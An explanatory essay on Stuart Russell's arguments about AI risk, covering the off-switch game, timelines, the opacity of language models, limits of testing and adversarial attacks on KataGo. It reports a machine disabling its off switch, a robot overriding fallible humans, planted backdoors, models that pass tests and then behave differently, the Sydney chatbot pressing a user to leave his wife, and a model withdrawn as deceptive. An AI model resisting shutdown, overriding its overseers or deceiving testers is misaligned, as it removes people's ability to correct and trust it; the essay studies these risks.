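# Stuart Russell on AI risk before and after ChatGPT and GPT-4

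## What did Stuart Russell argue about AI risk before ChatGPT?

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,500 universities use. In 2016 he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), and in 2019 he made his case to general readers in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. His view carries weight partly because he spent decades working on the methods he now criticises.

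OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By then Russell had warned for years that people could lose control of general-purpose AI (also called AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every relevant intellectual task. He worried about a very capable machine doing exactly what people had told it to do. He did not expect machines to become conscious and turn on their makers, an idea he called "not really on the cards" in *What is AI?* (2022), a World Economic Forum video interview.

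### The argument of *Human Compatible*

AI researchers have traditionally called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. In what Russell calls the standard model, people supply the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. For example, a route planner takes a cost function and searches for the path that minimises it, while a reinforcement learning system takes a reward signal and learns by trial and error which behaviour collects the most reward. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, adds that control theorists, statisticians and economists frame their problems in the same way.

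The approach works for chess, where the rules define winning. Outside artificial settings, people can seldom write down everything they care about. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his daughter. In Russell's modern version, a machine is told to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds an efficient chemical reaction that also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate over several hours. A designer can add the oxygen to the objective, but the next plan may poison the fish, and a later one may poison the seaweed.

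This rarely matters between people, because a person knows that a request leaves things out. In Pomeroy's *The promises and perils of AI*, a fuller transcript of the same interview, Russell imagines sending someone for coffee in a Paris hotel that charges 13 euros a cup. A sensible helper would come back and ask, but a machine built on the standard model has no reason to, because it is designed to treat the stated objective as complete.

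Russell also argued that people can't count on being able to switch off a machine that has a fixed objective. The machine is more likely to achieve almost any such objective if it stays on, or as he put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A capable planner will therefore tend to find ways of protecting its power supply, even if it has no survival instinct.

Critics found this picture of intelligence odd. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objected that it requires an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued similarly in the *New York Times* in 2019 that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgment. The main question is whether understanding what people want also gives a machine a motive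 to act on it, and in the standard model it does not. A machine could predict that people would object to losing their oxygen, but the prediction would change its plan only if its objective gave their objection some weight or if they could get in the way. Pinker also argued that nobody would hand such power to an untested machine, which is a claim about human prudence that Russell's theory cannot settle.

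Russell's remedy is to change the definition. Machines should be *beneficial*, which means that their actions are likely to achieve our objectives. He proposes three principles:

1. A machine's sole objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

"Preferences" here covers a person's ranking of all possible futures, much of which nobody could put into words. For example, Russell could not tell a machine whether he would like durian fruit, because he does not know. "Behaviour" includes commands, choices and failures to act. The principles guide researchers in framing the mathematical problem, unlike Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which are rules for a robot to consult. Russell's long-term goal is provably beneficial AI, designed so that researchers could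 argue mathematically that it is safe and useful to people.

### The off-switch game

The assistance game is the mathematical form of the three principles. A human and a machine share one payoff, which depends on preferences that only the human knows. The machine starts with probabilities over what the human might want and revises them as it observes what the human does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell co-wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, applies this to a minimal case. A robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

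Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.2 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows the true value permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot therefore serves its own objective better by leaving the switch alone.

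The general result has the same shape. If *U* is the action's value to the human, then the gain from deferring to a perfectly rational person, compared with the robot's next best option, is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · Pr(*U* < 0) }.

The first term is the expected benefit from the good cases, and the second is the expected harm from the bad ones. In the example they are 8 and 4, so the gain is 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible. The human's decision gives the robot information about *U* without any loss to the robot.

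If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, however, acting and waiting both yield 10 and deferring gains it nothing. That would be harmless if people never made mistakes. Suppose instead that the person makes the wrong call some fraction of the time, whether the action is good or bad:

| Robot's probability that the action is worth +10 (otherwise −20) | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring | Human error rate at which the gain disappears |
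|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | about 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that has learned a good deal therefore has reason to override anyone who is even slightly unreliable. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. Designers cannot simply make the robot very unsure of everything, because it then becomes useless, and the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. A later extension, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), supports the central point by proving that when the human is only imperfectly rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch.

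The machine is designed to learn what people want, so its uncertainty should shrink over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this the main objection to Russell's programme, under the name "problem of fully updated deference", which is also the title of Arbital's article on it. A machine that is unsure of its goal has reason to study people until they can teach it nothing more. After that it pursues its best estimate, much like a machine with a fixed objective. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about what that colour is.

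Russell's answer in the book is that the machine must never assign zero probability to any possible human preference. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at CHAI, explained in his newsletter's summary of the book that the machine would start with simple hypotheses about what people want and add others when those explain behaviour badly. Shah thought this could work in principle but might need too much computation, and he did not see how it would handle preferences that change. He also thought the objection was weaker than it looks, because a machine that had correctly learned everything about human preferences would know that people do not like to be killed. The trouble comes when the machine's beliefs are wrong, and Ryan Carey had already argued, in a paper that Shah also summarises, that a shutdown button is there as a last resort and should not depend on those beliefs being right.

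The answer also does little to address human error. Although a 1% doubt is not zero, in the table it protects the switch only when people err less than about 2% of the time. Russell offered a research programme for this problem. He wrote in 2022 that machines will need realistic models of how people think, because a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose.

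### Social media as an early case

Russell's usual example of a badly chosen objective already at work was the software that selects what people see on social media, whose objective is clicks or time spent on the platform. Showing people what interests them gets clicks, but Russell argued that it is more effective to show a user a series of items that gradually turns them into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. The software can do this without understanding people. In the account he gave Pomeroy, it represents each user as a history of perhaps the last thousand items and clicks, and learns which next item brings the most clicks in the long run. He thought the companies had probably not intended this effect, but that the revenue then gave them a reason not to change it.

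How much harm this has done is uncertain. Russell based the claim on mathematical models he and his colleagues had built, because the companies keep their data private, and he called the outside evidence suggestive but not conclusive. The example therefore illustrates a plausible mechanism better than it proves damage. It also raises a problem for his first principle, because one way to satisfy people's preferences is to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy, and people whose views have shifted usually endorse the new ones. Russell said that moral philosophy had no good answer to this.

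### Where large language models fit

In the examples of the Midas wish, the ocean machine and the click-maximiser, somebody chose the objective and could have written it down. In *If We Succeed*, Russell explicitly described the dangerous objectives as "ones that we ourselves have inserted". Shah had already questioned this assumption. He could imagine powerful AI arising from learning alone, in which case designers would also have to ask whether the trained system had really taken on the objective they used to train it. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem.

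ChatGPT, a large language model (LLM), is the kind of system Shah had in mind. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next word of text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more likely. After a vast number of these steps, the network can continue almost any text, including a question that calls for an answer.

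A likely continuation is not always helpful, so developers train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request. Developers use the rankings to train a second network that scores answers as those people would, then adjust the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Each stage of training has a fixed objective, first accurate prediction and then a high score, so the standard model describes the training well enough. It describes the finished system less well, because nobody specifies what an LLM should pursue in the world. If the LLM has acquired anything like a goal, that goal is somewhere in its parameters, where its developers cannot simply look it up. RLHF resembles Russell's third principle in that it treats human judgments as evidence of what people want. But the score reflects what raters approved of, which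 may differ from what is good for them, and the training pushes the model towards a high score as if that were the true objective. In an assistance game, the machine remains uncertain about what people want and keeps learning about it while it works. An LLM can ask its user a question, but RLHF does not guarantee that it will ask when the stakes are high.

### On the eve of ChatGPT

In late 2021 Russell presented his argument to a mass audience in the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks. He was the first computer scientist to give them, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). His theory had not changed since the book. In the last of the four lectures, BBC Radio 4's *AI: A Future for Humans*, he again called for researchers to abandon the standard model in favour of machines that are unsure of human objectives and willing to let people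 switch them off. He saw traces of the idea in menus, market research and democracy, which are all ways of asking people what they want.

*If We Succeed*, published in spring 2022, is the fullest statement of Russell's position before ChatGPT. Besides the off-switch theorem, he could point to a proof that, under certain assumptions, a machine solving an assistance game does not leave people worse off, and to work suggesting that such a machine will avoid disturbing things whose value it does not know. His list of open problems was longer. Researchers would have to rebuild search, planning and reinforcement learning without assuming a known objective. They had no settled way for a machine to weigh the interests of many people against one another, or to serve someone whose preferences change. Even a complete theory would not stop a malicious person from building an unsafe machine. Russell had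 long compared unregulated algorithms with medicines before drug regulation, and he was not hopeful about this problem.

Russell wrote little about language models in the essay. He said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, showed "intriguing abilities" to answer questions, but he judged the language understanding of current systems "brittle and often parrot-like" and did not think general-purpose AI was close. He predicted, while acknowledging that many colleagues disagreed, that within the coming decade the field would move away from deep learning as a complete solution and back towards systems built from separate, intelligible parts based on logic and probability, with neural networks mainly handling raw perception. Such systems would have suited his programme, because engineers can analyse what they know and how they reason. The decade is not over, but ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 with further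 training, came out later the same year.

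## Does he now expect human-level AI sooner?

Russell usually refuses to say when human-level AI will arrive, and the few estimates he has given are rough. He probably expects it sooner than he did in 2019, but the best evidence for that is a single remark from January 2026. Several of the short timelines attributed to him come from people he was quoting or appearing alongside.

### Estimates before ChatGPT

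In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gave three reasons for not predicting when human-level AI would arrive. First, forecasters had a bad record. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Second, there would be no single threshold, because machines would overtake people in one area after another. Third, the remaining obstacles were conceptual, so nobody could predict when they would be overcome. He quoted John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who in 1977 had guessed "five to 500 years".

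At a World Economic Forum meeting in January 2015, Russell said that, barring catastrophes, superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. He prefaced the remark with "strictly off the record", but within two hours the *Daily Telegraph* had published it under a headline about robots overrunning humanity "within a generation". In the book he put his timeline at "say, eighty years", which he called considerably more conservative than a typical researcher's, and he thought success in the next few years "quite unlikely". In Martin Ford's book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he again gave his children's lifetime as his estimate for AGI, and admitted that this was a hedge because medicine might lengthen their lives.

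By June 2022, Russell's estimate sounded closer to those of his colleagues. He told the World Economic Forum that the median expert expected general-purpose AI around 2045 and that he was "a little more on the conservative side". Taken literally, his remark puts it decades earlier than eighty years from 2019, so part of any change came before ChatGPT. But this was a spoken aside, and in his essay that spring he had written that McCarthy's range of five to 500 years still held.

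### What he told the Senate

In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than they had estimated (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who had once thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away or more and now said 5 to 20 years. He also repeated an unnamed researcher's view that it was possible "from now onwards". He gave no date of his own. He thought more data and computing power were unlikely to lead to AGI by themselves, and noted reports that developers were running out of good text to train on.

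Readers could mistake a senator's forecast at the hearing for Russell's. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal told the three witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", then asked whether countermeasures were within reach. Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, replied that it could take a few years or a couple of decades. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to give dangerous help with biological weapons in two to three years, and truly autonomous models perhaps not much later. Russell talked about research funding and mathematical guarantees. He neither adopted nor corrected the senator's date, but nobody had asked him for one, so his silence is weak evidence of what he expected.

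In another exchange, Russell described spending three years negotiating with a social media platform for access to its data, only for the company to back out. Senator Amy Klobuchar then said that "we don't really have 3 years to spare on AI", and Russell agreed. He was agreeing that regulators could not afford such delays, not predicting AGI within three years.

That December, Russell (2023) was still cautious, calling claims of imminent AGI "hard to evaluate" in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a Senate forum on AI. He wrote that people have no practice judging something that has absorbed thousands of times more text than any human, and that an answer that looks original may be a blend of existing ones.

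### One chance in four

Russell came closest to a new forecast in an interview that the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) published on 29 January. His gut feeling was that the breakthroughs needed for AGI had about a 25% chance of arriving before the AI investment bubble burst. Otherwise, he thought, companies would fail to deliver what they had promised investors. If the breakthroughs came in time, he said, the world would have AGI systems more powerful than people and no way to control them.

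He did not say when the bubble would burst, so we have to supply that date to turn the figure into a timeline. For a rough comparison, suppose "eighty years" in 2019 meant an even chance of AGI within eighty years, with the same chance each year. The probability of AGI within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/80).

| If the bubble lasts another | Chance of AGI by then on the eighty-year timeline | Years to an even chance of AGI, if the chance by then is 25% |
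|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4% | 12 |
| 10 years | 8% | 24 |
| 33 years | 25% | 80 |

The two statements are consistent only if the bubble lasts about 33 years, which is longer than most people would call a bubble. So he does seem to have shortened his timeline, possibly by a lot. The calculation doesn't support much more than that, because both inputs are guesses. The yearly chance is also probably higher while investors are spending trillions of dollars than it would be after a crash, so the last column is probably too low.

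Other recent statements add little. In December 2025 the podcast The Diary of a CEO interviewed Russell under a title that called 2030 a possible "point of no return". According to the blurb for The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), the episode explains how AGI "could replace humans by 2030". Both are the producers' advertising, and neither gives a probability or a forecast from Russell. A summary of his February 2026 appearance on the AI Futures podcast, Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), reports a quite different view. He thought AGI was still several major breakthroughs away and that scaling had allowed the industry to ignore the limits of its approach. In November 2026 he warned that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could be dangerous within a year, but that warning concerns harm from systems that may fall well short of AGI.

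### The missing breakthroughs

Russell's reasons for doubting short timelines have changed less than the timelines. In 2019 he wrote that if the world's best AI researchers combined all their best ideas with unlimited resources, the resulting system would still fail in the real world. Faster machines would only give the wrong answer more quickly. He has described what is missing in similar terms since at least 2018:

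| Year | Language and knowledge | Learning and discovery | Acting over long periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Turning text into knowledge a machine can reason with | | Constructing high-level actions |
| 2019 | Understanding books, with common sense | Building new concepts on old ones | Discovering high-level actions |
| 2022 | Understanding language | Using knowledge cumulatively | Making decisions over long timescales |
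| 2023 | A consistent internal model of the world | Truly cumulative learning and discovery | Planning and managing activity over long timescales |

His example of cumulative learning is LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from two merging black holes in 2015. The physicists knew what signal to look for because they had Einstein's theory, which rested on concepts such as mass, force and fields that scientists had developed over centuries. Russell argued that no machine could detect such waves by looking for patterns in raw data alone.

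Acting over long periods is hard because it involves so many steps. Russell estimated that doing a PhD takes about a trillion actions, if you count each command to a muscle. People instead plan in larger units such as "apply for a visa", which their language and culture supply, and fill in the details as they go. Russell wanted machines that could invent such units for themselves.

Russell's requirement for language changed most after ChatGPT. In 2018 he told Ford that a good test would be for a machine to read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems with the right derivations. By 2023 LLMs could discuss almost any subject, and he asked instead for a design that "necessarily leads to a consistent internal world model". As evidence that ChatGPT lacked such a model, he noted that it made things up and contradicted itself on simple facts, though he called this evidence anecdotal.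 The new requirement continues the old one, since he had always wanted language to produce knowledge that a machine could reason with. But it is harder to test, because checking for a consistent world model means knowing what goes on inside the network, not just marking exam answers.

In his testimony, Russell called LLMs probably "a piece of the AGI puzzle", but said that researchers did not yet know the shape of the piece or which others they needed. He pointed out that a page torn from a book also displays intelligent words, yet nobody thinks the paper is intelligent. He said LLMs clearly do more than paper, but he did not know where they stood between the page and its author. In 2026 he told Handelsblatt that reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, were closer to AGI than pure language models but probably still not enough. He declined to say what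 new ideas the field needed.

### Preparing without a date

Russell uses a story from nuclear physics to explain why we should act now even if nobody can date these breakthroughs. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 2018 Russell told the story to explain why he would not estimate when AGI would arrive. He told it again in his 2019 book and his 2023 Senate testimony, where he concluded that it is foolish to bet against human ingenuity. He also told the senators that it is far better to prepare now and find there is time to spare than to prepare too late.

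The story is good evidence against confident predictions of "never", but weaker evidence that AGI could arrive suddenly. Russell wrote that the problem went from impossible to "essentially solved" in under a day, but Szilard did not yet know of an element that would sustain the reaction. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in uranium only in late 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. Experts can also predict advances too early, as Simon's failed forecast shows. In 2019, Russell took some comfort in AGI needing several breakthroughs, whereas Szilard had needed one.

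Still, preparing early makes sense even if the timeline is long. If it takes twenty years to work out how to control AGI, the chance that AGI arrives within those twenty years is about 16% on the eighty-year timeline above. Because the risk might include extinction, that chance easily justifies paying some researchers to start. Russell made the same point when he argued that if astronomers saw an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would say it was too soon to worry.

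The economist Robin Hanson objected in his review of the book, *Russell's Human Compatible* on Overcoming Bias, that Russell was asking for much more than a few researchers. Russell wanted the whole field to give up fixed objectives, at enormous expense and perhaps eighty years early. Hanson compared this to warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. He thought people should save their resources until they knew more, because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like in the way we know an asteroid's path. He expected them to know a lot more a decade before advanced AI arrived.

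Hanson was right that it is hard to prepare for a machine whose design you don't know. Russell's theory assumed a machine with an explicit objective, but the systems that arrived were LLMs, which don't fit it well. The wait, however, was much shorter than eighty years of progress would suggest. Hanson was writing in 2020, and within six years AI agents were doing a professional's full day of programming. Early preparation therefore makes most sense where it takes little effort or is useful for many kinds of AI. More drastic measures, such as rebuilding an industry or halting part of it, need better evidence about timing than the story of Szilard provides.

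### How his 2023 list has aged

Russell also told the Senate that the LLMs of the time had no memory beyond the text in front of them. They could not deliberate for long before answering, because each input passed through a fixed number of layers. As a result, they had difficulty with complex plans. They could not reliably add long numbers despite having seen millions of examples, and he said nobody had "the beginning of an idea" of how they could make a discovery like LIGO's.

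Much of this is now out of date. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models complete software tasks that take a professional a full day, and that Anthropic says its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code. A system that can do this can write a program to add numbers of any length, so the arithmetic problem no longer matters much in practice. It can also plan and correct itself over hundreds of steps. Each new word still passes through a fixed number of layers, but a reasoning model can write pages of working before it answers, and every word adds computation. Agents get around the memory problem by saving notes and files and rereading them later. Russell described the architecture correctly, but it turned out to limit LLMs less than he expected.

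80,000 Hours also reports that AI has made breakthroughs on famous mathematics problems, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs mostly blend existing answers. LIGO remains a harder test in some respects, because physicists had to design and build an instrument and then wait for a signal, whereas a computer can check a proof at once. A day of programming is also much shorter than a PhD. But the gap is far smaller than it was in 2023, and Russell's doubts have sometimes become outdated within months. In January 2026 he was still citing independent studies in which programmers felt more productive with AI but weren't.

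He had warned the senators that "complacency is not advisable", because many groups were working on these weaknesses. One of his examples was Auto-GPT, an early attempt to turn GPT-4 into an agent that could act without waiting for instructions. Amodei told the same hearing that such systems were not yet very effective but might be an early sign of what was coming.

### Scaling or new methods?

Russell predicted that scaling *alone* would not lead to AGI, and by scaling he meant training on more data with more computing power. These advances count against his prediction only if that kind of scaling produced them. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* points to evidence that recent gains came mostly from a different kind, giving a model more computation while it answers. That needed new methods, because a model has to learn to use the extra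 time well.

If most of the gains did come that way, they support Russell's view that scaling up the 2023 approach would not be enough. But he had also said that the core ideas for the missing pieces came largely from outside deep learning, and that claim looks less right. Developers built today's agents mostly by training neural networks better and letting them work for longer. He can reply that reasoning models borrow the older idea of searching through many possible steps, which is how he described them to Handelsblatt.

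It is hard to tell whether any of the three breakthroughs he listed in 2023 has happened, because he gave no test for them as concrete as the chemistry exam he had described to Ford. In both 2019 and February 2026, he said several breakthroughs were still to come, although AI systems had changed enormously in between.

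## Why does he say large language models cannot be shown to be safe?

In May 2023 Russell told CNN that there was "no way to show that large language models and their descendants are safe", because nobody understands how they work inside. In *Human Compatible*, the danger he described came from a badly chosen objective. His argument about language models does not depend on such an objective, and it applies to systems already on sale as well as to AGI.

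### The argument from opacity

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company must show that a high-stakes system meets a safety criterion before releasing it.
2. Showing this requires understanding how the system works, because tests cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs it could receive.
3. Nobody understands how LLMs work inside.
4. Therefore nobody can now show that an LLM meets such a criterion.

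Russell's rule about release comes from other industries. He told the Senate in 2023 that providers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power have to show that their products are safe before they sell them, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it."

Russell calls LLMs opaque because people don't understand how they work, not because developers keep them secret. He asked CNN's readers to picture an LLM as a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion adjustable links. Some developers publish every setting, but a list of a trillion numbers doesn't explain why the network gives one answer rather than another. AI companies have said much the same. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* said in October 2023 that this ignorance makes it "hard to certify that a model is truly safe". In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki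 (2026), titled one section "Intellect we don't fully understand".

Russell concludes only that nobody has shown LLMs to be safe, not that they are unsafe. Similarly, an engineer could not certify a bridge whose builder kept no drawings, even though it might stand for a century. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) judged most current LLMs "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Someone could hold both views and also accept Russell's conclusion.

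Russell's claim about LLMs leaves open the possibility that some AI systems could be proved safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) comes closer to ruling that out. It models an agent as a fixed language model that repeatedly writes programs, runs them on a general-purpose computer and reads the results. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no single method can predict the behaviour of every possible program, and the same limit applies to an agent that can write any program. But engineers have proved particular programs correct when they designed them with a proof in mind, and Russell's hope for provably beneficial AI depends on doing the same. He also made his claim about LLMs "given that we don't know how they work", so it would no longer apply if somebody found out.

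### What testing can establish

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*pN*). This falls below 5% once *pN* exceeds about 3. So if *N* trials produce no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure | Machine time at one hour per trial |
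|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Russell has in mind a limit like one in 100 million for the risk of extinction. The same limit on failures per conversation would not be very strict for a chatbot, since a service handling a billion conversations a day would still fail about ten times a day.

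Making the trials realistic is harder than running enough of them. A company can run thousands of copies at once, and 300 million short conversations at a cent each would cost $3 million. But the formula assumes that the trials resemble real use, and developers cannot know in advance what millions of users will ask. A model that could recognise a test might also pass every trial and behave differently afterwards. Nobody can run a trial in which the failure is human extinction, so testers can only look for warning signs, such as a system copying itself, and judge where they might lead.

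Russell gave the Senate an extreme example of a failure that testing would miss. Researchers had shown that whoever trains a network can plant an undetectable backdoor, then get any output they like by supplying a specially constructed input. Ordinary trials would almost never include that input, so 300 million successful trials would be no evidence against a backdoor.

### Superhuman programs that lose to a trick

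Russell's best evidence that excellent average performance can hide a serious weakness comes from his own group. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, describes a second program trained to beat it. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. This adversary instead played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it got better at exploiting KataGo rather than at Go. It could query KataGo's network but could not see the parameters.

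The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too early. The researchers blocked that trick and trained again. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Letting KataGo look further ahead helped only somewhat:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
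|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 (already superhuman) | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but at ten million positions KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Russell told the Senate that an "average human player" could do this, which is more than the paper showed.

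KataGo's team responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a version searching 4,096 positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and newly trained attackers beat them all. One attacker won 91% of games against the strongest KataGo of late 2023, whose training had included ring positions for about a year, by using a different trick that made it give away two stones. A version trained through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence lost 81% of games to a new attacker, and a program with a different kind of neural network lost 78%.

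The defences did offer some protection. The attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when its opponent searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking any known attack took little computing power, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

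KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals trained with it. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses, because people don't normally play that way. This is only indirect evidence about LLMs. Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and the ring attack took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. But LLMs accept a far wider range of inputs than a Go program, and plenty of people are trying to make them misbehave.

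### Goals that nobody chose

Russell also claims that LLMs may have acquired objectives from the people they imitate, and that we have no way to find out which ones, whereas KataGo's objective was known to be winning. This claim is new since *Human Compatible*. He thinks this problem is worse than the King Midas problem, where people at least know what they asked for.

In a 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell argued that training a language model on human text might give it human goals. People write for reasons such as winning an election, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them, and a system with the same goals would be good at producing the same kind of text. He suggested that a model might learn a separate mode for each goal, just as a multilingual model learns one for each language even though its training data mixes them. Once something in a conversation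 activated a mode, the model would choose words that further that goal. Different users could activate opposite goals, so the same model might persuade one person that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

His example is Sydney, a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine that used a pre-release version of GPT-4. In February 2023 Sydney told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose, over many pages, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, Sydney helped him and then went back to saying it loved him. Russell thought the "natural explanation" was that something Roose said had activated a goal, though he admitted there could be others.

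At least two other explanations are plausible. Roose had invited Sydney to express its dark side, so it may have been playing the part he asked for. Or the text may have reinforced itself, since each declaration of love became part of the input and made another more likely. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts, which would help whichever explanation is right. A better test would be whether the model changes tactics when one approach fails, as someone with a goal would. The lines Russell quoted to the Senate are mostly repetitive, which fits self-reinforcing text at least as well as a goal.

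Russell's general argument gives a reason to suspect that LLMs acquire goals, but it does not demonstrate that they do. A network might represent a goal in order to predict text without pursuing it, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer would say without wanting to kill anyone. In 2023 Russell was not too concerned about GPT-4 going rogue, because it was bad at long-term planning. Agents can now work for hundreds of steps, so if somebody activated a goal by accident, an agent would have much longer to do damage.

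### "Bad dog"

Russell compares RLHF to saying "bad dog" whenever a model does something wrong and hoping it learns to behave. A dog scolded for lying on the sofa may learn to stay off it only when its owner is home. With a model, the trainers don't know what inside the network produced the bad answer, so they can't tell whether the correction removed the cause.

He told the World Economic Forum that OpenAI was proud of a model that misbehaved 29% less often than its predecessor. He said the operator of a nuclear plant could not excuse explosions by saying they were hard to prevent. He also thought RLHF worked against the first stage of training, which teaches a model to produce plausible text. An invented citation to a newspaper article is plausible because it looks just like the citations in real articles.

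The comparison is a little unfair, because RLHF's scoring network extends the corrections to answers that no person has rated. Russell lists RLHF among the methods for learning human preferences and describes it as a special case of an assistance game. He objects to treating it as a guarantee, because it makes bad behaviour rarer without establishing how much remains, much as KataGo's extra training stopped the known attack but not the next variant.

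### Can we trust what we don't understand?

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing exactly how it works. Regulators approve medicines based on trials, so showing that something is safe doesn't always require understanding how it works. By the formula above, if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a given side effect, the trial rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000, which is good enough for many medicines.

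Russell can reply that a missed failure does much more harm with advanced AI. A rare side effect harms patients one at a time, and the regulator can withdraw the drug, but people may be unable to withdraw an AI system that has escaped their control. Patients in a trial also resemble later patients more closely than a developer's test questions resemble everything the public will type. This reply is good for catastrophic risks but weaker for a chatbot that handles refunds, because a company can measure and correct the chatbot's errors. The opacity argument is therefore stronger when the safety criterion is stricter. Russell admitted to the Senate that nobody yet knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival.

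Tests can also identify a dangerous model even when nobody can explain its behavior. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had found it deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. "I think it's about time," Russell said. The decision is compatible with his argument, because a few deceptive answers can show that a model is unsafe, but no number of honest answers can show that it will stay honest. Companies and regulators can still act on test results while they wait for a better theory.

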